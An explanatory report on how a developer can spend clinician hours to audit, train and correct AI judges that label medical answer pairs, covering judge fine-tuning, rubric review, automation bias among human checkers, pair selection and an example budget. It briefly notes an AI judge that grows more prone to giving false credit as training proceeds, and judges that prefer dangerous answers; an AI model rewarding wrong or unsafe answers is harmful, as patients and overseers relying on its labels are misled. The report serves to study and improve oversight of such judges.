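An audit can show that a judge prefers the dangerous answer in 9 of 80 pairs about drug interactions, but it doesn't correct the judge. A developer with spare clinician hours can use them to train the judge, improve its rubrics or check some of its labels by hand. Training the judge has the best measured return per hour, although the experiment that measured it involved scoring single answers rather than choosing between two.

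### Training a judge on clinicians' scores

After finding that leading models often disagree with physicians, Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, to score answers as physicians do. They started with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters that a hospital can run on a single large graphics processor.

Buckley and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A 5,000-by-5,000 table of weights contains 25 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction from two thin tables, which at their setting would contain only 160,000 numbers in total. They suspect that this limit and a short training run stopped the model from memorising its few examples.

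Each rubric had its own correction, so the two diagnosis tasks, which used the same rubric, shared one. Training used 2 to 46 cases per task, usually with many scored answers per case, and testing used the rest. Weighted kappa is in brackets.

| Task | Before training | After training | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published puzzle cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
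| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Treatment and management decisions | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Reasoning in written notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Diagnosing real emergency patients | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

Agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points and reached the level of a second physician on three of the five tasks. The largest gain came from 93 scored answers to two cases. One physician could score that many answers in about eight hours, at five minutes each. But that task was tested on only four other cases, and treatment decisions on only three, so the gains on new cases could be quite different.

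On the emergency cases, raw agreement rose but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 (0.63 on average over three training runs). The trained judge's scores were more often within a point of the physicians' scores, but they reflected the differences between good and bad answers less accurately. This is possibly because the judge was trained on these cases together with the puzzle cases, where physicians gave higher scores.

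Most answers in such datasets get high marks, so a model can do fairly well by learning to give the most common score. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues divided the scale into thirds and repeated examples from the less common thirds, up to five times each, to make the three groups closer in size. On the written notes, this raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.72 but barely changed raw agreement. On the other tasks, it made little difference to kappa, and on three of them raw agreement was slightly higher without it. Repeating the rarer examples is still a sensible precaution for medical safety, where the rare low scores matter most.

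Putting the physicians' scores into the prompt is easier than training, but it didn't work reliably. Adding five scored examples lowered agreement on the written notes from 76% to 67%, and using software that searches for a better prompt lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Nagar and colleagues also tried five examples with two judges, and accuracy changed by at most about a point.

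Nagar and colleagues chose not to train their judge on clinicians' labels because they feared that, with only about 100 cases per specialty, training would build one specialty's stylistic preferences into the model. Buckley and colleagues trained successfully on less data, but they aimed to reproduce the scores of particular panels. In Nagar and colleagues' study, surgeons and family doctors wanted different kinds of answers, so a judge trained on either group's labels would have been wrong for the other.

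A judge trained on physicians' scores also learns their mistakes. In one test, GPT-5 was given only the first words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue, and it suggested an overactive thyroid and two common heart-rhythm problems. The correct diagnosis was an abnormal opening between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, caused by an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron, a judge trained this way, gave GPT-5's answer full marks, possibly because the physicians who provided its training scores were lenient.

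Testing the judge against the same physicians who scored its training examples could easily miss this kind of error. A developer can reduce the risk at no extra cost by having one group of clinicians score the training examples and another label the audit set. It can also be useful for a judge to learn a panel's habits. Buckley and colleagues suggest using local physicians' scores to adapt a national test, and a clinic in Rwanda could adapt an American judge in the same way.

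Some of PrecepTron's gain may come from matching the physicians' strictness, which matters less for preference labels. The developer should therefore measure the gain on preference pairs before relying on it.

### Writing and correcting rubrics

Nagar and colleagues had the same four clinicians do three different jobs, so the jobs can be compared. In the first round, the clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which model had written each. In the second, they reviewed AI-written rubrics of about 11 criteria per case. They could reject, reword, reorder or add criteria, and they didn't see the answer to be graded until they had finished. In the third, they graded that answer against the rubric they had approved.

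The clinicians agreed much more when judging whether an answer met a criterion (kappa was 0.75 between the two surgeons and 0.66 between the two family doctors) than when choosing between two answers (0.03 and 0.05). The surgeons' low figure for choosing between answers is misleading, because both nearly always chose the same model and they agreed on 78% of pairs. The family doctors' low figure reflects real disagreement, since they agreed on only 47% of pairs, counting ties as a separate choice.

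There is a case for spending clinician time on rubrics when the two responses in a pair differ on several competing qualities. Two doctors may disagree about whether a thorough answer is better than a brief one, but agree that only one of the answers mentions the bleeding risk. Rubrics are most useful for such factual points. Qwen3-32B's grades agreed with the clinicians' at a kappa of 0.53 on accuracy criteria but only 0.24 on communication criteria.

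The clinicians rejected about 11% of the AI-written criteria as unsuitable. They rarely changed the rest, and one surgeon made nearly all the changes.

| Clinician | Criteria reworded | Criteria added | Written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 33 | 30 | 42 |
| Surgeon B | 5 | 0 | 69 |
| Family doctor A | 0 | 0 | 275 |
| Family doctor B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The family doctors may have changed nothing because the rubrics for their cases were good. Family doctor A wrote 275 comments, so he or she was clearly paying attention. But the doctors may also have accepted criteria they wouldn't have written themselves. Nobody wrote a rubric without seeing the AI draft, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

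### How AI drafts influence the people who check them

Even experienced clinicians anchor on an AI's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

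Physicians also miss errors in written drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

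Training physicians to use AI doesn't seem to remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice.

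None of these clinicians labelled preference pairs or checked rubrics. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied a closer task, though with crowdworkers instead of experts. Its 410 workers assigned topics to excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccines and health. Only some workers saw topics suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a topic counted if at least three chose it.

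The workers' majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% without suggestions and by 81% to 87% with them. When Schroeder and colleagues treated the workers' labels as correct, the suggestions raised GPT-4's average F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79, even though GPT-4's labels hadn't changed. An audit set could raise the AI labels' score in the same way if clinicians saw those labels.

Suggestions also made the workers agree more with each other. All five agreed on 8% of labels without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted the model's choices in advance. High agreement among clinicians who have all read the same AI draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is right.

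Checking a draft doesn't always save time either. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers took about 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and their physicians, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors in AI drafts can slow doctors down.

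A labelling form should also make rejecting an AI label as easy as accepting it, and ask for any explanation later. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-extracted figures from company reports. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after flagging an error. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors.

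It is best for clinicians to decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with an AI that was right 70% of the time according to the dataset's own labels. In the AI session, they recorded a diagnosis and their confidence, saw the AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. A developer who keeps clinicians' answers from before and after they see the AI's can measure how often it changed their minds and check whether the changes were improvements.

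The experiment also shows why the reference needs to be independent of the AI. Measured against the dataset's labels, help from the AI raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. But the AI had learned from labels of the same kind, so students could get credit for copying an AI error that also appeared in the labels. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainees regrade the images. On the 27 images that this panel considered clear, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. The smaller number of images explains part of the difference between the two results. The panel members also often disagreed before they discussed the images, so their grades may not be better than the dataset's labels.

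For routine checking outside the audit set, clinicians can record their own choice on every pair before seeing the AI's, or on a random fifth of pairs if that takes too long. Before opening an AI-written rubric, a clinician can note the two or three points that matter most. If the notes include "bleeding risk with warfarin" and the rubric doesn't, the developer has found a gap that the clinician might have missed if only asked to approve the rubric.

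*Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts label cases independently before any discussion, then reconcile only selected cases.

### Choosing which pairs clinicians see

Clinicians never see most AI labels, so it matters which ones they do see. One option is to let the AI judge decline to label pairs it can't assess, and send those to clinicians. Philipp and colleagues let nine models decline when grading 19,000 answers to German medical questions. Physicians could also decline, and their median rate of doing so rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest.

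Seven of the nine models declined at most 0.51% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, two of the best graders, never declined. The two models that declined most often were the weakest graders, and difficulty had little effect on how often they declined.

This test may understate what judges can do. The instructions told graders to decline when they lacked the medical expertise to judge, which makes sense for a neurologist facing a question about pregnancy but perhaps not for a general-purpose model. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Still, a developer can't assume that a judge will flag the cases it needs help with just because the form allows it.

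Disagreement between model judges is a more promising signal. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used non-medical texts, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time when language models gave a text the same label, but only 60% of the time when the models disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting physicians' disagreement on HealthBench, but they didn't test disagreement between judges as a predictor. They cite a study that predicted disagreement about eye scans much better, with an AUC of 0.78, so how well disagreement can be predicted probably depends on the task.

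Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 1,500 wrong. A different judge disagrees with it on 2,000 pairs, including 800 of the wrong ones. Clinicians who check those 2,000 pairs will find an average of one error per 2.5 pairs, compared with one per 6.7 if they check pairs at random. But the other 700 errors are among the 8,000 pairs on which the judges agree, so clinicians who check only the disputed pairs will miss them.

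Nagar and colleagues' results show how large that blind spot can be. On spine cases where both surgeons made the same choice between the team's model and GPT-5, four of five AI judges matched the surgeons less than 15% of the time. The percentages imply about 22 such pairs, and all four judges must have chosen the answer the surgeons rejected on at least 15 of them. If a developer had used those four judges and sent only disputed pairs to clinicians, at most seven of the 22 would have reached a clinician. The surgeons strongly favoured longer answers, so they weren't necessarily right, but the developer wouldn't have known that they disagreed with the judges on the other pairs.

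Some pairs should go to clinicians regardless of the judges' verdicts. A developer can use a list of high-risk drugs, such as warfarin, to select questions that mention them, and similar rules to select questions about children's doses and possible emergencies. These checks will miss questions from a patient who takes warfarin but doesn't mention it, so clinicians should also check a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree.

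Experience with general-purpose data suggests that selective checking can improve a large dataset. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set hardly improved their reward model, while adding pairs selected with the help of human checks improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 of the selected pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and automated methods guided by their work handled tens of millions more.

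The result supports having clinicians improve the process that labels the rest of the data rather than correct individual labels. Even so, the checking took nearly 20 trained annotators about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Physicians would cost far more, and errors about drug interactions are harder to spot than most errors in general-purpose answers.

### Repeating the audit

An audit becomes outdated when the judge, the trained model or the medical advice changes, but these changes require different amounts of clinician time.

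A new judge needs little or no clinician time at first, because the developer can run it on the existing audit set. Philipp and colleagues used successive models to grade the same 200 questions. Kappa with the physicians' consensus was 0.595 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash, but the intervals overlap, so the gain is uncertain. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 Nano were almost the same, at 0.541 and 0.560. A developer who compares many judges should hold back some pairs for the final choice.

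A new version of the trained model needs new labels because its answers are different. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a judge gave false credit more often as training went on, so the first repeat audit should come early. About 60 pairs would show whether agreement has fallen sharply, and the developer can label more if it has.

When a guideline changes, clinicians need to review only the pairs that depend on it. If a new warning affects 40 pairs in the audit set and three clinicians relabel each one at five minutes per label, the work takes 10 hours of clinician time. The developer should also search the training data for the same topic, because thousands of AI labels may reflect the old advice.

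### An example budget of 200 hours

The budget below is illustrative and has not been tested. It assumes that a developer has 100,000 AI-labelled training pairs, that a clinician takes five minutes to label a pair or score an answer, and that writing a rubric takes 18 minutes, as it did for Shah and colleagues' clinicians. At $130 an hour, the total cost is $26,000.

| Use | Hours | What the hours pay for |
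|---|---|---|
| First audit | 60 | 240 pairs, each labelled by three clinicians |
| Training the judge | 15 | 90 answers, each scored by two clinicians |
| Rubrics | 15 | 50 rubrics for the most dangerous types of question |
| Review of selected pairs | 60 | 600 pairs, with a second clinician on 120 of them |
| Later audits | 50 | 200 new pairs, each labelled by three clinicians |

More than half the clinician time goes to audits, because without them the developer can't tell whether anything else has worked. The first audit should come before clinicians do any other work, and it should cover about 160 pairs from dangerous types of case and 80 drawn at random. If it shows that the judge does well on minor symptoms but badly on drug interactions, the rubrics and training examples can focus on drug interactions.

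The 90 scored answers follow Buckley and colleagues' advice to start with 50 to 100. They also recommend including answers from both weak and strong models, since a judge trained only on good answers learns little about bad ones. None of these answers should come from the same cases as the audit set, so that the developer can test the trained judge on the audit pairs without using more clinician time.

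The 600 reviewed pairs are only 0.6% of the training data, so correcting their labels would hardly change the trained model. They are mainly useful for revealing patterns in the labeling errors. A reasonable split is 400 pairs from dangerous types of case, 100 on which judges disagree and 100 on which they agree. If clinicians find that the judge repeatedly overlooks interactions with blood thinners, the developer can add a criterion for them and relabel every pair involving these drugs, or remove those pairs from training.

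The developer should change the split if the first audit justifies it. If the clinicians disagree on most pairs, there is no consistent standard for a judge to learn, and the 15 hours for training it would be better spent on writing clearer rubrics and more complete questions. If the judge fails on only one type of case, and that type has 500 training pairs, clinicians can label all of them in about 42 hours.

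Nearly every figure in the table depends on the assumption that each label takes five minutes. In Nagar and colleagues' study, surgeons took a median of 13 to 18 seconds to choose between two answers, and family doctors took 35 to 55 seconds. At that pace, 200 hours would yield many times more labels, but clinicians would have no time to look up a dose. If each label takes ten minutes rather than five, the audits and the review would cover only half as many pairs.
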